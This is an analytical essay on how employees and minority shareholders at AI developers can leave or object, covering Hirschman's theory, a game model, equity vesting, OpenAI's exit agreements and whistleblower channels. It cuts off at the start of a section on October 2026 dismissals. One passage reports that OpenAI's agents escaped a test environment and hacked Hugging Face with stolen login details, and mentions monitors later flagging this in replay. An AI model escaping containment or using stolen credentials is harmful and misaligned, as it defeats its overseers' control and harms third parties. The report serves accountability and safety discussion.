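# Exit and Voice Inside AI Developers: What Staff and Minority Shareholders Can Do When They Disagree

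## What are exit and voice, and what makes them credible?

Exit and voice are two ways to respond to an organisation that has started to go wrong. Exit means leaving, as when an employee resigns or a shareholder sells their shares. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within, for example by complaining to a manager, petitioning, voting at a shareholders' meeting or reporting to a regulator. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the pair in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about decline in firms, organisations and states.

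Hirschman's terms, exit and voice, fit AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, rather well. These companies make public promises about how carefully they will test what they build. Outsiders often have no good way to check, but employees, directors and some investors see more. Any of them who thinks the company is acting wrongly can object, leave, do both or keep silent. Whether this has any effect depends on what they would lose by leaving or by speaking up, and on how much losing them would hurt the company.

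### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman saw exit as an economic remedy and voice as a political one. A customer who switches brands doesn't have to argue with anybody. The firm's managers learn from the lost revenue that something is wrong, but not what. Voice is slower and more awkward, but people who complain usually give their reasons.

Exit and voice can interfere with each other. One of Hirschman's examples was a publicly funded school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about quality notice first and move their children to private schools. The school loses the people best able to point out what went wrong, and it has no financial incentive to improve, so it stays bad. Hirschman concluded, oddly, that a tight monopoly might be preferable in cases like this, because the demanding parents would have to stay and complain. An AI developer whose most worried safety researchers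 resign first could lose its critics in the same way.

Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that delays exit long enough for people to try voice. He expected it to be stronger where joining had been hard. In a workplace, however, managers may treat an employee who objects as disloyal and regard those who say nothing as the most loyal.

In 1970 Hirschman thought that exit undermined voice, since people protest less when leaving is easier. He noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, which ended their protests at home. But when thousands of people left East Germany in 1989, their departure led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Hirschman acknowledged in a 1993 article that exit had set off voice there and that the two had worked together.

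Easy exit can weaken voice by removing the people who would have used it, or strengthen it by letting them threaten to leave. Researchers have struggled to predict when each will happen. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of three decades of work on the framework, called the results "somewhat disappointing" and attributed this to a theory that looks simple but lumps together different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty.

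### The insiders, and what the company has promised

The people with a stake inside an AI developer are in very different positions.

- Research staff design and train the models. The best of them are hard to replace.
- Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and build the safeguards. They often see the worrying evidence first, but a company can release a product without them more easily than without the people who trained it.
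- Product staff turn models into services and feel the pressure of release dates most directly.
- Contractors label data, rate answers and probe models for faults, often through an agency. They usually have little job security and no shares.
- Staff who own shares or options are employees and part-owners at once, so a decision that they dislike may also make them richer.
- Outside minority investors own part of the company but cannot outvote those who control it. In a private company they may also struggle to find a buyer.
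- Minority directors sit on the board and see its papers, and the other directors can outvote them.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the influence of AI staff to a shared culture and to high demand for scarce talent. He quoted a newspaper report that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers who dislike what a company does should "vote with their feet". He contrasted their position with that of gig workers who do small online tasks for the same industry. The pay figures are old and describe the top of the market. The contrast is more useful, because the right to leave gives much less influence to workers whom the company can quickly replace.

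The main document setting out what a company has promised is usually its safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. The typical framework names some dangerous abilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon), sets out how the developer will test for them, and states what protections must be in place before the developer trains or releases a model with those abilities. The developer writes this policy and can generally rewrite it, so it matters whether anyone inside can give it a reason not to.

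### The exit-voice game

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game between a citizen and a government. The game was designed for cases such as taxes and dictatorships, but its structure also applies to an employer and a member of staff.

The game differs from Hirschman's account in two ways. Hirschman imagined decline as an accident that managers would want to fix if they heard about it, while in the game the organisation has done the damage on purpose and gains from it. Both situations occur in companies. Executives may welcome a complaint that a team forgot to run a test, but if they decided to skip the test themselves, a complaint that only informs them will do nothing. The game also defines loyalty as staying without protest, whereas Hirschman treated it as a feeling.

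Suppose a developer has told its staff that it will test every new model for six weeks before release. Management cuts this to one week, and a researcher disagrees with the cut. In the game, she first chooses whether to leave, stay silent, or speak. If she speaks, management either gives way or ignores her. If management ignores her, she then decides whether to leave.

| How it ends | Researcher gets | Company gets |
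|---|---|---|
| She leaves quietly | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks and management gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks, management ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |
| She speaks, management ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |

The 1 is the value of the thing in dispute, here the five lost weeks of testing. The company keeps this value unless it gives way. E, her exit value, is what she gains or loses by leaving rather than staying and accepting the decision. L, the company's dependence on her, is what it loses if she leaves. The cost of voice, c, is her time and effort plus any punishment from the company for speaking, up to dismissal.

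None of these has to be money. A researcher who would feel complicit if she stayed has a higher E than a colleague with the same shares and job offers, while one who thinks a less careful person would replace her has a lower E. But much of E depends on contracts, such as the terms on which departing staff keep their equity.

Each player can foresee what the other will do later, so one can solve the game by working backward from the last move. Four sets of numbers cover the possible outcomes.

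**Voice succeeds (E = 0.3, c = 0.2, L = 1.5).** If she speaks and management ignores her, leaving gives her 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and staying gives her −0.2, so she would leave. Management can predict this. Ignoring her would bring the company 1 and giving way would bring it 1.5, so management would give way. She can predict that too, so speaking is worth 0.8 to her, compared with 0.3 for leaving quietly and 0 for staying without speaking. She speaks, and management restores the six weeks.

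**Silence (E = −0.2, c = 0.2, L = 1.5).** Only her exit value has changed, perhaps because she would forfeit shares. If she spoke and management ignored her, leaving would now give her −0.4 and staying −0.2, so she would stay. Management would therefore ignore her, because that gives it 2.5 and giving way gives it 1.5. Speaking would lower her payoff by 0.2 and achieve nothing, so she keeps quiet, even though the company needs her as much as before.

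**Quiet exit from a company that can spare her (E = 0.3, c = 0.2, L = 0.6).** She would again leave if management ignored her. But giving in is now worth only 0.6 to the company, while letting her go is worth 1, so management would let her go. She would get 0.1 from speaking up and then leaving, and 0.3 from leaving at once, so she leaves without speaking up.

**Quiet exit because the burden of speaking is too great (E = 0.3, c = 0.8, L = 1.5).** Management would give way if she asked, but she would get only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 by asking, and she gets 0.3 by leaving. She therefore leaves, and the company ends up with 1 instead of the 1.5 it would have had if she had asked.

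In general, if management refuses, she has already spoken, so c no longer affects her choice and she leaves whenever E is above 0. Management gives way only if E is above 0 and L is above 1. She speaks only if both of those conditions hold and E is no greater than 1 − c.

A threat or promise is credible if its maker would have reason, or be legally bound, to carry it out when the time came. In the second case above, a threat to resign is not credible, however angry the letter is. Clark and colleagues think voice works because people can exit, which reverses Hirschman's view that people decide whether to exit based on how well voice might work. They also insist that a credible exit threat is not enough, because an organisation that can do without the dissenter will ignore her anyway.

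Across the four cases, the company's best result is 2.5, which it gets when a researcher it values would be worse off leaving. An organisation that depends heavily on its members therefore has the strongest reason to make leaving painful. Clark and colleagues interpret the Berlin Wall this way. By 1961 the East German regime knew that it relied on its citizens to keep the economy going, and by closing the border it took away their ability to leave and, with it, their influence.

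The game does not determine who deserves to win. Clark and colleagues point out that an organisation that gives way is not inherently good, since the people with leverage may want something that is bad for everyone else. Product staff eager to ship could use the same leverage to get the testing cut.

### Silence is no proof of consent

Even when nobody at a company protests against a weakened safety policy, some staff may still object to it. The researcher in the second case objects to the decision from start to finish, yet she behaves exactly like a colleague who is happy with it.

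An observer also cannot tell from the staff's silence whether the company needs them. An employer ignores people who cannot leave, whether or not it depends on them. East Germany looked stable and fairly independent of its citizens for decades. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans who had seemed loyal began to demonstrate, and the regime turned out to have depended on them.

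Silence can also be a sign of power. Clark and colleagues extend the game by letting the organisation first decide whether to take the benefit at all. In the first case, the company gets 1.5 if it leaves the six weeks of testing alone. If it cuts them, it will have to restore them after a dispute that leaves it with less than 1.5. It therefore never makes the cut, and the researcher never has to object. In the fourth case, the company also does better to leave the testing alone, because the cut would make her resign. In the other two cases the company makes the cut, because nothing she can do would leave it worse off for having done so.

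Staff who stay quiet might therefore agree with the company, be powerless, or be so valuable that management has already dropped whatever would upset them. Counting petitions and resignations will not show which explanation is right, and it will miss the influence of the most powerful staff. Telling the explanations apart requires looking at what people would lose by leaving or speaking up.

### Why a promise to listen may not last

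Companies often promise to hear objections. The credibility of such a promise depends on whether the company will want to keep it when someone objects, and its incentives can change before then.

Dependence can fall. Clark and colleagues argue that if a government might need its citizens less in future, its promises to respect their wishes later are not credible, and citizens who can withdraw may do so at once. For the researcher, this would mean that L falls from 1.5 to 0.6 and the first case becomes the third.

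The company's gain from overriding an objection can also rise. The game sets this gain at 1, but more generally it is some amount B. Management gives way to a researcher with a credible exit threat when L, the company's loss if she leaves, is greater than B. Suppose six weeks of testing would cost the company 1 in delayed sales and her departure would cost it 1.5, so management keeps its promise. If a rival is then about to release a similar model, the same delay could cost 3. Management would now let her go, even though she is as valuable and as ready to resign as before, and the executives may have been sincere when they made the promise.

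The usual remedies are an enforceable contract, enforcement by an outsider, and reputation. Each penalizes the company for ignoring the complaint. Suppose this penalty is D, and B is again 1. In the third case, the company now gets 1 − D from ignoring the researcher and 0.6 from giving way, so it listens if D exceeds 0.4. In the second case, where she cannot leave, it gets 2.5 − D from ignoring her and 1.5 from giving way, so D must exceed 1. The penalty has to be larger here because there is no threat of exit. A large enough penalty makes voice effective even for someone who cannot afford to resign, which nothing in the original game could do.

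A contract supplies the penalty through damages or a court order. It protects only those who have rights under it, and the parties can agree to change it. An employee also has to prove the breach and pay for the lawsuit. Management weighs the expected penalty. If a court would award damages of 2 one time in five, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is not quite enough to change the third case. A safety framework on a company's website is ordinarily not a contract with the staff.

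Under outside enforcement, a regulator or another body with power over the company does the enforcing, and it can act without waiting for an employee to sue. Someone still has to tell the regulator, and in a dispute about how long a test ran and what it found, that person will often be an insider. This remedy therefore depends on insiders being able to speak up without suffering much for it.

Reputation can hold a developer to its promises without a court, because a developer that breaks its word may lose the trust of job candidates, investors or customers. This works only if outsiders see the breach and agree that it was one, and if the company expects to need their trust later. Executives who believe that the next release will decide the whole race may not care much about keeping that trust. Reputation is probably weakest when the company would have to give up the most by listening to staff,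 which is when staff would most want to rely on it.

None of these penalties helps in the fourth case, where management would have conceded anyway. There, what a person loses by speaking has to fall from 0.8 to below 0.7, which means protecting people from retaliation.

### What the game leaves out

The biggest omission is collective action. The citizen in the game may be a group, but Clark and colleagues assume that its members have already solved the problem of acting together, and remark in a note that solving it may be necessary for influence but is far from sufficient. For employees, this problem is a large part of the difficulty. If twenty engineers each have an L of 0.1, the company can ignore any one of them. Together their L is at least 2, and probably more, because a team is harder to replace than twenty separate people. Yet if the protest wins, the engineers who didn't take part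 also get the testing back, so each has a reason to let the others take the risk. Belfield lists commitment to collective action, alongside economic factors, among those that decide whether workers prevail over management.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Clark and colleagues, argues that barriers to exit can themselves give people power, because those who cannot leave have a reason to organise. On this view, people have influence when leaving is easy and when it is very hard, but less influence in between. If so, the second case is too gloomy. But part of the disagreement is about words, because Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of loyalty as exit, including working less. In their terms, a group that stops work without resigning has found a way to exit. The reply adds an explanation of why people might look for one. It also suggests a worry about well-paid AI staff, since someone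 who could leave at a bearable loss may have neither a strong threat nor much reason to join with colleagues.

Clark and colleagues also assume that a complaint causes the company the same trouble whether or not it gives way, so they leave that trouble out of the basic version of the game. This is fair for an internal memo but wrong for a complaint that the researcher will take to a regulator or a newspaper only if management ignores her. In that case the company can avoid the added trouble by giving way, so it works like the penalty D.

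People in real companies often speak up without success, which never happens in the four cases because everyone in them knows E and L. If the researcher is unsure whether the company needs her, she has to judge how likely management is to give way. With E = 0.3 and c = 0.2, speaking is better than leaving quietly if she puts that chance above 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%. Sometimes she will speak, management will refuse, and she will resign.

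Management may also be unsure whether she would leave. If so, it should give way whenever the chance that she would is at least 1 ÷ L, which is two in three when L is 1.5. People with no real exit can then get their way because management cannot tell them apart from people who have one. Clark and colleagues conclude that uncertainty tends to help the dissenter and never helps the organisation, and they advise people without a credible threat not to reveal that they lack one. A company that would give way, however, has good reason to make that known, because if its staff doubt it, some will leave without asking.

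## What does it cost an AI employee to leave or speak out?

In the exit-voice game, the researcher's exit value and her cost of voice were given. At a real developer, both depend largely on when her shares vest, the company's rules on selling them, what she signed when she joined, and what the company asks her to sign when she leaves. Employment law and immigration rules also matter, and they differ a lot between California and London.

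### Vesting

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions. Both usually vest over about four years, and someone who leaves early forfeits whatever has not vested.

Most equity grants start with a "cliff", a period in which nothing vests. The first 25% usually vests after a year, according to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received such a grant in 2024. A quarter of his 14 million options vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. An employee dismissed in month eleven of a one-year cliff leaves with no equity.

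In April 2025, OpenAI cut the time new employees must wait before their equity starts to vest from twelve months to six, and in December it told staff that it would end the wait altogether. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, adds that Elon Musk's xAI reportedly made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). She probably meant technical risks, but the change also means that a new hire who objects to a release has less to fear.

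Most of Anthropic's stock units require four years of service, and none could vest until the company's stock market registration took effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. An employee could therefore work for years before the listing without receiving any shares from these units.

Companies often make new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so an employee who gets them regularly will always have unvested equity to lose, however long they wait before leaving or speaking out. Anthropic gave Rao another 1.1 million options and 1.9 million stock units in February 2026, according to a companion article in Financial Express, when his first grant still had about two years left to vest.

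### Selling shares in an unlisted company

Vested shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. Some staff find private buyers, but the main route is a tender offer, in which the company or investors it chooses offer to buy staff shares at a set price. OpenAI held tender offers worth $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the summer of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). In the latest, OpenAI itself bought the shares from current and former employees.

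The company decides who may sell shares and how many. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open only to people with at least two years at the company, who could each sell up to 20% of their holding, capped at $2 million. Someone who had worked there for eighteen months could hold valuable shares and be unable to sell any.

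A researcher who resigns may still have most of her savings in the company's shares. If the company controls when she can sell them, it keeps some power over her after she leaves.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's staff held "units", a form of equity that entitled them to a share of profits. Until 2024, the paperwork they signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A release normally only waives legal claims against the employer, but the one departing staff received went much further.

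The journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Piper also reported that OpenAI could, at its discretion, exclude former staff from tender offers, so even those who signed had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

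The story came out because Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. He had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable systems. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he confirmed in an online comment on 11 May that he had not signed, and that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He explained that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

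The confidentiality agreement from his first day at OpenAI still applied, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets. Former employees are often in this position, which is awkward because the secrets may include the evidence for their opinions.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", according to Business Insider. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that he "did not know this was happening and I should have".

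Piper's second article, on 22 May, made the last part harder to believe. Vox had obtained company documents, and the blogger Hasnain reproduces some of its findings. One was a termination letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, that gave leavers 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, which would be around the time Kokotajlo left. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and according to Piper these gave OpenAI almost arbitrary power over that equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but the terms were not hidden from the people running the company.

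Altman's claim that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone gives in to it. AIWI quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who pointed out that everyone before Kokotajlo had apparently signed and could then no longer talk about it.

The clause penalized only employees who wanted to speak out after leaving. Someone who signed could leave quietly and keep their units, so OpenAI could lose its critics without the public learning what they thought.

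OpenAI quickly backed down, telling current and former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the clause, except where the promise had been mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Five have publicly confirmed that they were released.

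Whistleblowers then filed a formal complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and on 1 July 2024 wrote to its chair, asking the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and required them to tell the company about any contact with regulators, according to Nicodemus in Compliance Week. These allegations are more serious than the ban on criticism because they concern what staff could tell the government in private. The SEC has not disclosed any action on the complaint.

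Other developers had similar clauses. Anthropic's standard severance agreements included non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, now grades developers on whether they protect whistleblowing from such terms. In the January 2026 edition of its index that AIWI cites, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that no non-disparagement agreement can block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, so outsiders can't tell what their contracts contain. The same was true of OpenAI's contracts before May 2024.

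### Non-competes, notice and visas

A non-compete clause bars a person from working for a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes nearly all such clauses void, and since 2024 its law has covered agreements that employees signed in other states. Most staff there can also resign without notice, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually move from one developer to another within days, as long as she takes no trade secrets with her.

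English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect something like trade secrets. British contracts often set notice periods of several months, during which an employer can put someone on "garden leave", paying her normal salary while keeping her away from the office. She still has an employee's duties during that time, so garden leave can delay her public criticism as well as her next job. According to press reports in April 2025, Google DeepMind was holding some of its UK researchers to paid non-competes of up to a year.

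A non-compete with a year's pay mainly hurts a researcher who wants to move to a developer she considers more careful, because her knowledge will be a year old when she gets there. Someone who plans to leave the industry may welcome the paid year. The non-compete also makes the researcher's departure less damaging to the company she leaves, because no rival gains her skills in the meantime. In the game's terms, it lowers both E and L. Other things being equal, a threat to resign should therefore be less effective in London than in San Francisco.

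An employee on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. The UK usually gives sponsored workers a similar period. This deadline may hardly affect a sought-after researcher who plans to leave, because she can arrange a new sponsor before she resigns. It matters more if she speaks out, because the company could dismiss her before she has found one.

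### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two employees each receive equity worth $1.92 million, which vests at $40,000 a month over 48 months. The first twelve months' equity vests all at once at the end of the first year (a one-year cliff). The share price stays flat. One employee objects to a decision after four months, the other after three years. Each thinks speaking up carries a one-in-four chance of dismissal.

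| | Objects after 4 months | Objects after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Already vested | $0 | $1,440,000 |
| Unvested, lost by leaving now | $1,920,000 | $480,000 |
| Gained by waiting for the next milestone | $480,000, after 8 months | $480,000, after 12 months |
| Expected loss from speaking (one in four) | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Extra loss from refusing to sign an exit agreement like OpenAI's | $0 | $1,440,000 |

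The $1.92 million overstates what the new employee loses by leaving now, because most of it is pay for work he hasn't done, and another employer would also pay him for those years. His actual loss is the $160,000 for the four months he has already worked. Without a cliff he would keep that money, and his expected loss from speaking would fall to $80,000.

For the milestones in the table, both employees face the same expected cost of speaking out. If each thinks an objection has a 30% chance of success, each should speak only if changing the decision is worth at least $400,000 to them. But after a dismissal, the employee with three years' service would still have $1.44 million and the newcomer would have nothing, so the newcomer may well be more cautious.

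The exit agreement reverses which employee has more to lose. The newcomer loses nothing by refusing to sign, since he has no vested equity for the company to cancel. The employee with three years' service would give up $1.44 million, three times what she loses by resigning alone. She also knows more about how the company works, which makes her the more useful critic. Kokotajlo, with two years' service, was in her position.

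Waiting is the cheapest choice for both, but if the dispute is over six weeks of testing, the model will be on the market long before either milestone.

A rising share price makes leaving more expensive. Anthropic valued its stock at $17.66 a share at the end of 2025, and less than a year later it sold shares to the public at $83. With the same growth, the second employee's last $480,000 would be worth about $2.26 million. A rival can easily match her salary, but it would have to offer more than four times the original value of her yearly equity to replace what she leaves behind.

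### Staff who can leave cheaply

Some researchers can get an offer like that. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, competition for staff in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the most sought-after people also have favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their opinions online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously if they want to keep top researchers. For these people E is high and L is very high, the case in which voice succeeds.

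Past gains also make it easier to leave, because someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to give up several million more. In June 2026, $50.1 billion of the $98.2 billion in paper gains on Anthropic's outstanding stock options was on options that had already vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Money isn't the deciding factor for everyone, though, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested.

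But the typical employee is not in this group. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for at most 21 months. If their first grants vest evenly over four years, less than 44% of each would have vested by then. Half of the company's option wealth may be vested, but early employees probably hold most of the vested half.

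On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats the firings as a signal of how much dissent the company will tolerate, while OpenAI described the employees' conduct as a breach of trust. Both could be true. A rule against leaking is easy to defend, but staff who can't tell criticism from leaking will probably say less.

### What a stock market listing changes

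By November 2026, staff at the main developers differed in how easily they could sell their shares. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta receive publicly traded shares. xAI belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), which listed in June with a staggered lock-up that lets most earlier holders sell only in stages (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*, 2026). OpenAI had delayed its listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). Its staff still depended mainly on tender offers to sell their shares.

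Anthropic listed that month. The listing met the second condition for its stock units to vest, leaving only the service condition. It also gave staff a public market for their vested shares, but their sales are still restricted. They could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that after that, most employees must use a preset trading plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Companies usually impose this requirement only on senior executives.

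Such a rule makes sense because US law forbids people to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, and AI staff have plenty of it. A researcher who has just learned that a model failed a safety test may be breaking the law if she sells shares the next morning. With preset plans, executives can share more with staff without worrying that someone will trade on it, which should help staff who want to raise informed objections.

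The same rule makes selling a poor form of protest, because the sale may come too late for anyone to connect it with the decision that prompted it. An employee who objects the day after a window closes could wait about three months for the next one and then another 60 days, or about five months in all.

An employee who leaves after a listing still forfeits her unvested shares. The loss may feel larger because she can look up the share price every day. A listing can also make criticism more awkward among colleagues. If a researcher's public warning lowers the share price by 5%, the shares her colleagues still hold lose 5% of their value.

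## What channels for dissent do AI developers offer, and have they held?

In June 2024, less than three weeks after the story of OpenAI's exit agreements broke, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. VentureBeat printed the letter in full with its signatures. All four signatories still employed at OpenAI withheld their names.

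They argued that developers know a lot about the dangers of their own systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to tell governments what they know. Insiders could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements meant that they could take their worries only to the companies that might be causing them. Ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because they focus on illegal acts and nobody yet regulated many of these risks. The signatories asked developers to make four promises:

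- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They would let staff raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
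- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The promise about confidential information was the most radical. The signatories said that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if their company had one, but should remain free to go public until it did. This would have given companies a reason to build a good channel, because without one they could not require their employees to stay silent.

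### What the developers promise

When it announced its revised Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) told employees they could raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy with a manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. They can also report anonymously through a 24-hour "Integrity Line". OpenAI forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies, including the SEC and the California Attorney General's Office.

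This gives the signatories some of what they wanted, and OpenAI had already dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024. But the Integrity Line opened in April 2024, two months before the letter, so the signatories at OpenAI evidently didn't think it was enough. OpenAI's own legal, compliance, security and employee relations staff handle reports of possible violations. The company says the board's audit committee may hear of some of them, but doesn't commit to telling it about any. The announcement names no independent organisation with technical expertise. The US agencies it lists deal with labour disputes, discrimination and securities, so an employee might have to explain a failure of model monitoring to officials who have never worked on one.

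OpenAI rejected the request about confidential information. It still prohibits current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance to US national security as a reason.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report possible breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It said that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

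xAI said in its risk management framework of August 2025 that employees have whistleblower protections when they take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. That is a high bar. A skipped test may be a serious matter long before anyone could call it an imminent threat. Google and Meta have company-wide codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and offer anonymous reporting. Those channels serve the whole workforce and handle everything from harassment to bribery.

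A channel built for reporting violations may be of little use to someone who objects to a change in the rules. The researcher whose company cut its testing from six weeks to one could report a breach if the safety framework required six weeks, but not if executives had amended the framework first. At OpenAI she could still complain, because the policy covers safety issues in general, but the procedure OpenAI describes in its announcement is for possible violations of law or policy.

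### How the written promises score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On the criterion of "speak-up culture", roughly whether staff can raise concerns without fear, xAI scored 75% and OpenAI 25%.

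This result is odd because OpenAI has a policy on raising concerns, and the Future of Life Institute graded it far above xAI on whistleblowing. The explanation is probably that Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks, while OpenAI keeps its promises to staff in a separate document. They also acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A developer could raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework, and the score would not fall if it later fired someone who relied on that paragraph. The scores are therefore not evidence that an engineer at xAI can object more safely than one at OpenAI.

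Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A promise to protect critics might therefore carry some legal weight if it is in that framework, but none if it is only in a staff handbook.

They also found that few developers have anyone suited to receive a complaint. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Without such people, a complaint about a rushed release is likely to go to someone who reports to the executives who rushed it.

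### Warnings before 2026's dismissals

Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work on their own for long periods, got out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. With stolen login details, they then hacked Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. This account comes from a letter by twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cited The New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

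So the warning reached people with the power to act on it, and they chose speed. In the exit-voice game, the gain from shipping on time was larger than anything the two employees could threaten. OpenAI said in October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A known attack is easier to catch, but the result suggests that better monitoring was worth asking for.

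Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried going to the board. He had written a memo warning that the company needed to better protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones, and he sent it to the directors after a major security incident. By his account, summarised in *OpenAI #8* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, HR told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

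OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, the month it opened the Integrity Line, and gave a leak as the reason. He disputed this and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. This is only his side, but if what he says about the warning is accurate, OpenAI punished him for taking a security concern to the people legally responsible for the company.

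### The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had come from Anthropic, Balesni had been a founding member of the testing group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

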